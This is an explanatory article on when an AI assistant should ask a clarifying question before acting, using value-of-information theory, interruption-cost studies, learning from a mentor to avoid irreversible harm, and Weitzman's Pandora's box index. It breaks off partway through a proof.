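# When an AI assistant should ask before acting: optimal search theory and clarifying questions

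## The choice between asking and acting, and what one question is worth

People rarely tell an assistant everything it needs to know. In an example from *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks to book a flight to London without giving a budget, a departure time or a tolerance for layovers. An AI agent (a language model that can act on a computer, for instance by buying tickets or deleting files) can guess the missing details or ask a clarifying question, which is a message meant to learn what the user wants before acting. Guesses are sometimes wrong, but questions take up the user's time, and an agent that asks about everything doesn't save the user any work.

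Researchers in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, have analysed this kind of trade-off since about 1960 under the name "value of information". A doctor considering a scan and an oil company considering a test well must both judge whether the likely findings would improve the decision by more than they cost to get. A related field, the economics of search, studies how long a person should keep gathering information before making a choice. Researchers have only recently applied either theory to AI assistants.

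### One request with two readings

Suppose a user tells the agent managing a company's server to delete "the old backups". Two sets of files fit the description. One dates from before the company moved to new hardware, and the other consists of nightly copies more than a month old. The agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the first reading and 0.3 to the second. Deleting the set the user meant is worth 10. Deleting the other set is worth −20, because someone will need those files and they can't be recovered. The agent can also delete nothing, which is worth 0.

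The user's *intent* is what they actually want, here the removal of one particular set. The request is *underspecified* because it fits several intents that call for different actions. The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible intents. A *payoff* is a number for how well an action serves a user with a given intent. The *question cost* is the time, attention and delay that one question imposes on the user, in the same units as the payoff. The figures here are stipulated, and it would be harder for a designer to estimate these costs in practice.

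If the agent deletes the older set without asking, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. If it deletes the nightly copies, its expected payoff is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11. Without asking, its best choice is therefore to delete the older set, which is barely better than doing nothing. If it first asks which set the user means and the user answers truthfully, it deletes the right files and gets 10 in either case. The question raises the expected payoff from 1 to 10, so it is worth 9, and the agent should ask if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 9.

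Change one thing. The server now keeps deleted files for thirty days, so that after a wrong deletion the user grumbles, restores the files and gets the right set deleted in the end. That outcome is worth 6. Acting at once now has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, a truthful answer still brings 10, and the question is worth only 1.2. With a question cost of 1.5 the two cases come apart:

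| | Permanent deletion | Reversible deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of deleting the right set | 10 | 10 |
| Payoff of deleting the wrong set | −20 | 6 |
| Expected payoff of the best action now | 1 | 8.8 |
| Expected payoff after a truthful answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the question | 9 | 1.2 |
| Value minus a question cost of 1.5 | 7.5 | −0.3 |
| What the agent should do | Ask | Act |

The agent is exactly as unsure in the left column as in the right.

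When a truthful answer would settle the matter, and deleting on the best guess is better than deleting nothing, the question is worth the probability that the best guess is wrong times the loss from the mistake. That is 0.3 × 30 = 9 for a permanent deletion and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for a reversible one. If asking carries a loss of 1.5, the agent should delete permanently without asking only if it is at least 95% sure, since 1.5 ÷ 30 is a 5% chance of error. For a reversible deletion, 62.5% is enough.

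This is a problem for a common design, in which the agent asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. An agent with a 95% threshold would pester users about deletions they could reverse in a minute, while one with a 62.5% threshold would permanently delete files when it was only 70% confident. Dong and colleagues object to confidence thresholds for this reason, and add that designers have to tune them by hand for each task and each level of burden that a question imposes.

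### The general formula

Real requests have more than two readings, and answers often settle only part of the matter. The calculation keeps the same form. Write θ for an intent, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for the payoff of action a when the intent is θ. The value of acting now is the expected payoff of the best available action:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Now take a question q with possible answers y. The agent expects each answer with some probability p(y | q, b), and on hearing it would revise its belief to b_y. The value of information of the question is

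VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

To calculate a question's value, the agent finds the best action for each answer the user might give, averages the expected payoffs of those actions over the answers, and subtracts the expected payoff of the best action available now. The question cost is subtracted separately. In Dong and colleagues' procedure, the agent scores several candidate questions, asks the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and acts as soon as no candidate is worth its cost.

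Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, instead use the term for the whole expected payoff after the answer, which would be 10 rather than 9 in the permanent case. They then subtract the costs and compare the result with the payoff of acting at once. This leads to the same decision, but the figures in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

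The same formula works for unreliable answers. Suppose the user skims the question and names the wrong set one time in ten. Following the answer then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so the question is worth 6 instead of 9.

### Why free information does no harm to an agent that chooses well

Ignoring the burden of asking, the value of information is never negative. If a* is the best action under the agent's present belief, it is still available after any answer, so the best action at that point is at least as good as a*. The revised beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the answers that produce them, average to the present belief, so the expected payoff of a* averages to what it is today. An agent that picks the best action after each answer therefore does at least as well, on average, as one that never asked. The two do equally well only if a* would remain a best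 choice whatever the user replied.

So if an agent that chooses well declines to ask, the reason must be the cost of asking. An agent that chooses badly, though, can be made worse off by the answer itself. Suppose a user's answers are wrong four times in ten and the agent believes all of them. In the permanent case, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, compared with 1 if it had not asked. An agent that allowed for the errors would delete the older set if the answer pointed to it and otherwise delete nothing. Its expected payoff would be 1.8, so even this unreliable user's answer would be worth 0.8 to it.

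Language models complicate the choice between asking and acting because they don't consider every possible action. The agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built samples a few candidate actions from a language model and takes the one with the highest estimated payoff. They prove that, ignoring the burden of asking, asking is never worse than acting immediately as long as the agent samples enough candidates. If it samples too few, they may not include the action that the answer calls for.

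### Information gain

A popular alternative is to ask whichever question removes the most uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities in the belief. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The *information gain* of a question is how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of the belief about intent.

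For the backups, a belief of 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, and a truthful answer reduces it to zero. The information gain is 0.88 bits whether the deletion is permanent or reversible, but the value of the question was 9 in one case and 1.2 in the other. Entropy doesn't depend on payoffs, so estimating the information gain more precisely would not capture this difference.

A question can yield a lot of information and still have no value. Suppose the agent is also unsure why the user wants the files gone, and four reasons are equally probable whichever set the user has in mind. Asking for the reason yields two bits, more than twice as much as asking which set. But after any of the four replies, the older set is still the best guess at 0.7, so the agent does what it would have done anyway. An agent that ranked its questions by information gain would ask this one first, and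 if it asked nothing else, it would still delete the wrong files three times in ten. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize information gain because it can rate a question highly even when the answer has no bearing on the task, and because it doesn't account for some questions burdening the user more than others.

Information gain can be calculated without payoffs, which are hard to obtain. It can also be the better guide when later questions build on the answer to the first. Suppose an agent has to identify one of 100 equally probable animals and earns 1 for a correct guess. A question that splits the animals into two groups of fifty raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. "Is it a zebra?" raises it by the same amount, because a yes identifies the animal and a no leaves 99 candidates. Each question is therefore worth 0.01 if the agent can ask only one. If it can ask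 more, the even split is the better first question, and information gain reflects this: the split gains 1 bit and the zebra question 0.08 bits.

### When to stop asking

The animal game shows a weakness in valuing questions one at a time. Suppose each question costs 0.02. At the start, no single question is worth that much, so an agent that follows the *one-step rule* (ask only if the next question is worth its cost, ignoring later ones) guesses immediately and is right once in a hundred games. Seven questions that each halve the remaining animals are always enough to find the right one. They cost 0.14 in total and leave a profit of 0.86.

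What the agent faces, then, is a problem of *optimal stopping*: choosing when to stop paying for information and commit to an action. The exact solution gives every belief b a value W(b) that takes account of all the questions the agent might still ask:

W(b) = max { V(b), max_q [ −c + Σ_y p(y | q, b) W(b_y) ] }

The first term is the payoff of committing now. The second is the payoff of asking the best question at cost c and then acting optimally, which may mean asking again. The agent commits when the first term is at least as large as the second. Since W appears on both sides, solving the equation means working backwards from every conversation that might follow. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call such exact planning intractable for their problem, and note that existing solvers do not work on requests and goals in ordinary language. Their method looks one step ahead instead, as does that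 of Dong and colleagues.

None of this matters for the backups, because after one truthful answer there is nothing left to ask. Even some richer problems have a simple full solution. The best-known example is Martin Weitzman's rule for searching among options with hidden values.

### Origins

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate the value of information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In a typical problem, a manager had to work out whether to take a sample before making a decision, and how large the sample should be. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard applied the idea to entropy, the measure at the center of the theory of information that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. He argued that no measure that depends only on probabilities, as entropy does, could capture how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, because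 that also depends on the consequences. He illustrated this with a company bidding for a contract. The case against choosing clarifying questions by information gain is essentially Howard's argument.

George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) is about a buyer who must decide how many sellers to visit when prices vary between sellers and each visit takes time. Later economists let the buyer decide after each visit whether to make another, which made the problem one of when to stop.

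Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III applied the idea to clarifying questions in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018). They used data from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites where readers often respond to an incomplete post by asking for a missing detail, such as the version of the user's operating system. For each candidate question, their neural network estimated which answers were likely and how useful the post would be with each answer added. It then ranked the questions by expected usefulness, which Rao and Daumé called the *expected value of perfect information*, the textbook term for the value of an error-free answer. Their problem was narrower than the agent's because the payoff was the usefulness of a post rather than the outcome of an action, and the network ranked questions without deciding whether any of them was worth asking.

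### What OpenAI instructs its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its defaults. The October 2025 version has a whole section on the subject, and its central instruction is close to the decision-theoretic one. Before replying, the assistant should compare how bad a wrong assumption would be with how much a question would bother the user.

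The details below come from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI has since revised. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* on the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to this guidance. The latest version, dated October 29, 2026, reorganises the material around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

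By default, the assistant should attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would have too serious consequences or the task is too unclear. It should look for missing facts in the conversation, in files or on the web before it asks the user. OpenAI prefers that the assistant state an assumption, which the user can correct, rather than ask a trivial question. It treats the risk of an irreversible mistake, such as making a wrong payment or sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse, as a reason to ask first. These rules are guidelines, the document's lowest level of authority, so users and developers can override them, even implicitly.

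Some of the worked examples fit the theory well. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", it should ask which of three teams the user means, unless it remembers that the user follows one of them. A wrong guess wastes about one reply in either case, so the difference has to come from how likely each reading is. Rochester, New York, is much more likely than the other Rochester, while none of the three teams stands out as much. If a developer wants a piece of code translated and only code in return, the assistant should not ask at all, because the output may go straight into a program with nobody there to answer.

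OpenAI also warns against asking too often because, besides losing time, users who must approve every trivial step may start approving everything out of habit. Their answers then become less reliable, which lowers the value of later questions, including the one about the permanent deletion.

In the example closest to the backups, a user wants the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant just starts deleting. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to archive the promotional emails, so that the user can recover them, and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, then asks for the user's consent. Archiving moves the emails from the left column of the table to the right, because it reduces the loss from a mistake but leaves the assistant as unsure as before.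 By the same arithmetic, it also removes most of the reason to ask about the emails. If the assistant can restore them on request, it could often archive them without asking and ask only about the newsletters, where a mistake is harder to reverse.

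## Setting the cost of a question and the cost of a mistake

To apply the value-of-information formula, a designer has to put numbers on the user's time and on the harm from a wrong action. When a request has two readings and the user answers truthfully, only the ratio of those two numbers matters.

### The break-even confidence

In the backup example, a truthful answer was worth the probability that the best guess is wrong times the loss from the mistake. In general, let p be the probability of the more likely reading, c the question cost, and D the payoff of the right action minus that of the wrong one. The agent should ask when

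(1 − p)D > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/D

The *break-even confidence* is 1 − c/D. For the backups, it is 95% if the deletion is permanent and 62.5% if it is reversible.

A designer can estimate c/D without an absolute scale of payoffs by judging how many such questions the user would answer to avoid the mistake. If the user would answer up to twenty to save the files, c/D is 1/20, which gives the break-even confidence of 95%. If the user would answer fewer than two, the break-even confidence is below 50%, and the agent should never ask, because the more likely of two readings always has a probability of at least 50%.

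The best fixed threshold changes with the question cost, even when the tasks stay the same. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues had a language model play guessing games at several question costs. Among the simpler strategies they compared with their own method, a threshold of 0.9 did best when a question cost 0.01, and a threshold of 0.5 did best at 0.10. At 0.20, asking nothing did best.

The formula assumes that acting on the best guess is better than doing nothing. In the permanent case, this holds only if p is above two thirds. Below that, the agent would leave the files alone, and a truthful answer is worth 10 regardless of p.

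### Measuring the loss from a mistake

D compares two actions under the same intent, which is different from how bad the missing fact is for the user. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a test of how well AI agents get missing facts from people, illustrates this with a producer choosing a blend of ingredients. It measures a missing fact by *regret*, the payoff an agent loses by planning without it. The prices of two ingredients, glucose syrup and maltose, differ from those in the agent's records, and both new prices reduce the profit. Not knowing the glucose syrup price has a regret of 0 because the best blend stays the same, while not knowing the maltose price has a regret of 0.093 because the best blend changes.

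This method works when a computer can find the best plan both with and without the missing fact. For most everyday requests, the designer has to estimate D, and the estimate will be off. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the loss from such errors for a learning agent that can ask for advice at a cost. Suppose the agent's estimate of a question's value is never off by more than β, and it asks only if the estimate minus β covers the cost. Then it never asks a question that costs more than the answer is worth, and each question it wrongly skips would have brought a net gain of less than 2β. The bound treats each question separately, so it doesn't cover an early answer that would have improved later decisions.

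### Unreliable answers

Now suppose the user's answer is right with probability r, whichever reading is correct. An agent that follows the answer makes a mistake with probability 1 − r, and one that follows its own best guess makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. If r is greater than p, the question is therefore worth

(r − p)D

If r is no greater than p, the agent should keep its guess even when the answer contradicts it, so the question is worth nothing. For the user who names the wrong set one time in ten, the question is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, as before.

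OpenAI worries about users who approve everything out of habit. They are an extreme case. If the agent proposes its best guess and the user always says yes, the answer is right exactly as often as the guess, so r equals p and asking doesn't help, however high the stakes.

The formula allows for only two actions, so it would assign a value of zero to an answer from the user who was wrong four times in ten. That answer was worth 0.8 because the agent had a third action available: it could delete nothing when the answer contradicted its guess.

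### What interruptions cost people

Long before language models, Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research built software that decided whether to show a user an alert, such as a new email, by comparing the value of the message with the *expected cost of interruption*. To calculate this cost, the software estimated how likely the user was to be in each of several states, such as concentrating alone or talking to a colleague. It then multiplied each probability by the cost of an interruption in that state and added up the results. Users set the cost for each state by stating how many dollars they would pay to avoid the interruption.

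Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, filmed two people in their offices for five hours each while software recorded their computer use, calendars, nearby sounds and head positions. The participants then watched the videos and labelled each stretch of time as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. A statistical model trained on these records predicted the label correctly 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common label. The test moments were two-second slices picked at random from the same sessions as the training data, so the model would probably do worse on a new day. A model trained on one person was right only 28% or 32% of the time about the other, which is worse than guessing the most common label.

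A year later, *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the videos with a pop-up window that asked users from time to time whether they were busy. For four participants, the resulting models were right between 70% and 87% of the time. Collecting this data on the cost of interruptions also interrupted the participants, who found the pop-ups somewhat annoying.

One user in that study put the cost of an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free. Suppose an agent is 85% sure what this user wants, and a mistake would cost four dollars. If there is a 30% chance that the user is busy, a question has an expected cost of 30 cents. The agent should then ask if it is less than 92.5% sure, which it is. If the chance is 90%, the threshold falls to 77.5%, and the agent should act without asking.

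Lost time may be a poor measure of these costs. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German university students, answer emails as a company's human resources manager. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" asked them a question every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The questions were about personnel in one round and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party.

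| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, without the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, on a 20-point scale | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, on a 20-point scale | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The participants answered the emails faster when interrupted and made no more errors, but they wrote slightly shorter emails and reported more stress, frustration and effort. Mark and her co-authors suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. A designer who counted only the minutes spent on the emails would conclude that interruptions help. It made little difference whether the questions were related to the work, so an agent can't assume that a question disrupts the user less because it concerns their current task.

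Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University found that even a five-second interruption slowed people down on the next step of a seven-step computer task, as Medical Xpress reported in *Now where was I again?* (2009). This is compatible with the email study if people lose time just after an interruption and make it up later. The working paper *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) is harder to reconcile with the email study because it reports longer task times and no effect on stress. The effect of an interruption therefore seems to depend on the task, and figures from one kind of work may not apply to another.

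### Good and bad clarifying questions

The questions in these studies didn't help people with their own task, which a clarifying question should do. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested questions meant to help. They recruited 89 people online to search the web on four topics, for a total of 241 search sessions. In one task, participants planned a trip to Bellevue, Washington. A high-quality question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", and a low-quality one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

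| | No questions | Only low-quality questions | Only high-quality questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.65 |
| Session length in seconds | 67 | 69 | 90 |
| Relevant pages found | 1.86 | 2.17 | 2.96 |

Good questions made the sessions longer, but people found more relevant pages per second and were more satisfied. Bad questions left people less satisfied than no questions did, even though the sessions were hardly any longer. The differences in time and pages found were not statistically significant, and the study covered four topics, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

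Participants clicked on an answer to 63% of the high-quality questions they saw and 26% of the low-quality ones. If users ignore a question three times out of four, and the assistant learns nothing from their silence, the question is worth a quarter of what it would be if they always answered, and they still have to read it. A low-quality question may also make the next one less helpful. Average satisfaction was 3.04 in sessions where a high-quality question followed a low-quality one, and 3.33 where it followed another high-quality one.

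### Ways of charging for questions

Researchers mostly use simpler costs than these findings suggest. Dong and colleagues give every question the same cost, so k questions cost k × c. They call this a first approximation and note that their method would work with other costs. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model, users can set separate costs for reading a question, writing an answer and receiving a wrong action. In the break-even formula, the cost of a wrong action belongs in D, so including it in c as well would count it twice.

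| Cost model | What it allows for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every question | The number of questions | Their length, difficulty and timing |
| By word count | Long questions and long answers | Short questions that need a lot of thought |
| Rising with each question | Growing impatience | Whether the earlier questions were any use |
| By the user's state | Bad timing | The effort of answering |

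Whether the cost of a question stays flat or rises affects when an agent stops asking. Suppose the first question about the permanent deletion costs 1.5, the second 3 and the third 4.5. The break-even confidence then falls from 95% to 90% and then 85%, so the agent needs less certainty to act as the conversation goes on. If every question cost 1.5, the break-even confidence would stay at 95%.

None of the models in the table covers privacy or lost trust, both of which Dong and colleagues raise as concerns. The privacy cost of a question about medical symptoms depends on what the user reveals and who can later see it, and it can last long after the conversation. An agent that asks too often may lose the user's trust, leaving the user less patient with later questions that matter more. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) use a more general model, in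 which the cost depends on the entire exchange of messages and is zero if no messages are exchanged. This cost could include privacy and at least some of the lost trust, but they don't propose a way to measure it. An agent using this model would count each question's cost as the amount that question adds to the total.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

As mistakes get worse, the break-even confidence approaches 1. If the cost of a mistake, D, is 3,000 and the cost of a question is 1.5, the agent should act only if it is at least 99.95% sure. It would need very accurate probabilities to do this, because it would have to distinguish a 1 in 2,000 chance of error from a 1 in 200 chance.

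*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that starts without such probabilities. At each of T steps, the learner faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. It gets no other feedback. Every action carries some chance of a *catastrophe*, defined as any harm that can't be repaired. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe minus the learner's chance of doing so. Treating the mentor as a user who answers clarifying questions is an analogy, because the model has no hidden intent and the mentor demonstrates an action instead of explaining a request.

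Their first, negative result is that if the share of steps on which the learner asks for help shrinks towards zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. In their proof, the possible situations fall into many groups, and advice about one group doesn't help with the others. A learner that seldom asks gets no advice about most groups and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over many steps a catastrophe becomes almost inevitable.

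This holds even under an assumption they call *local generalization*, that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Write μ(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids a catastrophe in situation x, and π(x) for the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′, the assumption is that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side is the difference in safety between the right action for x and the action the mentor would take in x′. It is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

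To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues add a second assumption that the mentor follows a rule from a known set, which is simple enough for a learner to master in the ordinary setting, where mistakes can be repaired. They then give a method whose regret and share of steps spent asking for help both go to zero as T grows. The learner sometimes asks at random to improve its estimate of the mentor's rule. Otherwise it follows that estimate, but asks first if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The random questions keep its mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps the remaining ones from being very dangerous.

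Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to learners that must also do their task well. In their example of why help is necessary, a learner must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help or prior knowledge, it can't tell which is which. Under similar assumptions, they prove that a learner with a mentor can come close to the mentor's average performance while asking less and less often.

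A learner that asks less and less often may still ask very often. In their result, the number of requests grows at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the upper limit for a million steps is about 32,000 requests (3% of steps) with one feature and about 530,000 (53%) with ten. A learner may need far fewer if its situations resemble each other. For example, an agent that deletes the same kinds of files every week could soon stop asking about them, but one that gets a new kind of irreversible task every day would have to keep asking.

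The guarantees compare the learner with the mentor's record, so they are only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build such a system if no such person exists. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) considers an agent that has several mentors and hands control to one of them when its uncertainty makes acting risky. Over time, the agent's average performance approaches that of the best mentor.

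Sometimes nobody is available to ask. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the learner can decline to act in unfamiliar situations, just as the agent in the backup example can choose to delete nothing. Under certain conditions, this option is enough for it to learn while avoiding irreparable errors. But if every situation is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking.

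## Which option to check first and when to stop: Weitzman's index

An agent that looks only one question ahead can stop too early, and planning for every possible conversation is usually too much work. For one kind of search, though, a simple rule gives the optimal strategy. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies a searcher who can pay to learn what each of several options is worth and will take only one. Weitzman called this Pandora's problem.

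### Pandora's box problem

A searcher faces n closed boxes. Box i contains a prize worth Vᵢ. The searcher doesn't know Vᵢ but knows how probable each possible value is, and the value of one prize gives no information about the others. Opening box i costs cᵢ and reveals the prize. There may also be a fallback that the searcher can take without opening a box.

After opening each box, the searcher either pays to open another or stops and takes the best prize found so far, or the fallback if that is better. They keep one prize but pay for every box they opened, so they aim to maximise the expected value of the prize minus the total cost. Weitzman also allowed for delays and interest, which don't matter here.

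An assistant with several plans for the same request faces a similar problem. Opening a box corresponds to showing the user one plan and learning what it is worth to them, and the cost of opening the box is the question cost. This mapping is only an illustration, as Weitzman had job seekers, shoppers and research departments in mind.

Many clarifying questions don't fit the mapping. Suppose the user wants the assistant to organise a team dinner. Showing the user a particular restaurant is like opening a box, because the assistant can then book that restaurant. A question about one attribute, such as whether anyone is vegetarian, isn't a box because it contains no prize the assistant can take, though the answer may change the odds on several plans.

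Working backwards from every possible situation soon becomes impractical here too, because with 20 boxes there are more than a million possible sets of closed boxes. Weitzman showed that the searcher can instead give each box a single number without considering the others.

### The index and the rule

That number is the *index*, which Weitzman called the reservation price. The index of a box with prize V and cost c is the value of s that solves

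E[max(V − s, 0)] = c

Suppose the searcher already has a sure payoff of s and only this box is left. Opening it improves the payoff by V − s if the prize V is greater than s, and by nothing otherwise. The box's index is the value of s at which the average improvement equals the cost of opening the box. A searcher who already has more than that should leave the box closed.

Weitzman's rule is to open the boxes in descending order of index and stop once the best value found, including the fallback, exceeds the index of every unopened box.

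Suppose the assistant has three plans for the dinner. Plan A is a new restaurant, plan B is a cooking class that most people don't enjoy but some love, and plan C is the team's usual place. The assistant already knows what C is worth. It can book A or B only after showing that plan to the user.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the user likes it | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Probability that the user likes it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
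| Payoff otherwise | 0 | 0 | – |
| Average payoff | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Cost of showing it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Index | 8 | 15 | 6 |

For plan A, the equation is 0.5 × (10 − s) = 1, which gives s = 8. For plan B, it is 0.2 × (20 − s) = 1, which gives s = 15. In general, a plan that yields R with probability p and otherwise nothing has an index of R − c/p, if it is worth checking at all.

A box's index is also what a searcher could expect to earn from unlimited copies of that box. With unlimited plans like A, the assistant would show the user two on average to find one that succeeded, and would end up with 10 − 2 = 8. With unlimited plans like B, it would need to show five on average and would end up with 20 − 5 = 15.

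The assistant should therefore show plan B first, even though its average payoff is the lowest of the three. If the user likes it, the assistant stops, because 20 is more than A's index of 8. If not, the best available payoff is 6 from plan C, which is less than 8, so the assistant shows plan A. If the user dislikes that too, it books the usual place. The expected payoff is

−1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 8.6

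If the assistant starts with plan A, it should go on to plan B whatever the user says, because B's index of 15 is higher than both 10 and 6. Its expected payoff is then

−1 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10) + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 6) = 8.4

The team has the same dinner either way. The 0.2 difference comes from showing plan A in the one case out of five where plan B would have ended the search.

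### Why long shots come first

In Weitzman's example, an organisation is choosing between two technologies that would cut its costs. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes longer to develop, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The organisation should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, safer, quicker and better on average.

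Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, work through the example without the delays. The index is 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. Starting with omega has an expected payoff of 78. Starting with alpha has an expected payoff of 75, because the organisation would still want to try omega even if alpha saved 100.

The order depends on how good each option might be. Bad outcomes below an option's index don't affect the index, since the searcher would take something else in those cases. If plan A were worth 7 to a user who disliked it, instead of 0, its average payoff would rise from 5 to 8.5, but its index would still be 8 and the assistant should still start with plan B.

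A wider spread of values raises the index. If a plan costs 1 to check and its value follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 5, the index is about 7.5 when the standard deviation is 5 and about 14 when it is 10.

When every option would bring the same payoff if it worked, the rule is to check options in order of their probability of success per unit of time or money spent, highest first. An assistant looking for a lost file should search the folders in that order.

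### What the one-step rule gets wrong

For the dinner, the one-step rule also starts with plan B. With 6 already available, showing only plan B has an expected gain of 0.2 × 14 − 1 = 1.8, compared with 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 for plan A. But the two rules can lead to different first choices. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which a searcher already has 10. One box contains 14 with probability 0.5, another contains 18 with probability 0.2, and both are otherwise empty. Opening each box subtracts 1 from the searcher's payoff.

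| | Box with 14 | Box with 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from opening only this box | 1 | 0.6 |
| Index | 12 | 13 |
| Expected payoff of starting with this box | 11.3 | 11.4 |

The one-step rule starts with the wrong box. The loss is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

In Pandora's problem, the one-step rule can open boxes in the wrong order, but it stops at the right time. Opening a box is worth its cost exactly when the best value so far is below that box's index, and if no box is worth opening by itself, no sequence of boxes is either. The animal game was different because its questions build on each other, whereas the contents of one box give no information about the next.

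### Why the rule is optimal

Weitzman proved the rule by induction. He assumed that it works for some number of boxes and showed that, with one more box, it is worse to start with any box other than the one with the highest index. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, give a much shorter proof, which they needed for a study of auctions where bidders must pay to find out what an item is worth to them.

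The idea comes from finance. Suppose an investor pays for every check and, if the searcher takes the plan, receives whatever it is worth above its index. For plan A, the investor pays 1 and receives 10 − 8 = 2 half of the time. For plan B, they pay 1 and receive 20 − 15 = 5 one time in five. The investor breaks even on average on both, as long as the searcher always takes a plan that turns out to be worth more than its index. The searcher pays nothing for checks and gets min(V, s) from the plan they take, the smaller of its value and its index. *Matching with Nested and Bundled Pandora Boxes* (Bowers and Waggoner, 2024) calls this the *capped value*.

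For the proof, let Iᵢ be 1 if the searcher checks plan i, and let Tᵢ be 1 if the searcher takes it. Each is 0 otherwise. The capped value is Kᵢ = min(Vᵢ, sᵢ). The fallback counts as a plan with a checking cost of zero and a capped value equal to its worth.

1. **Rewrite the cost.** The searcher decides whether to check plan i before learning Vᵢ, and the other plans give no information about it. Since cᵢ = E[max(Vᵢ − sᵢ, 0)], the expected spending on plan i is E[Iᵢcᵢ] = E[Iᵢ max(Vᵢ − sᵢ, 0)].

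2. **Limit what each plan can contribute.** The searcher can take a plan only after checking it, so Tᵢ ≤ Iᵢ. It follows that

 E[TᵢVᵢ − Iᵢcᵢ] ≤ E[Tᵢ(Vᵢ − max(Vᵢ − sᵢ, 0))] = E[TᵢKᵢ]

 The two sides are equal if the searcher always takes a plan that turns out to be worth more than its index.

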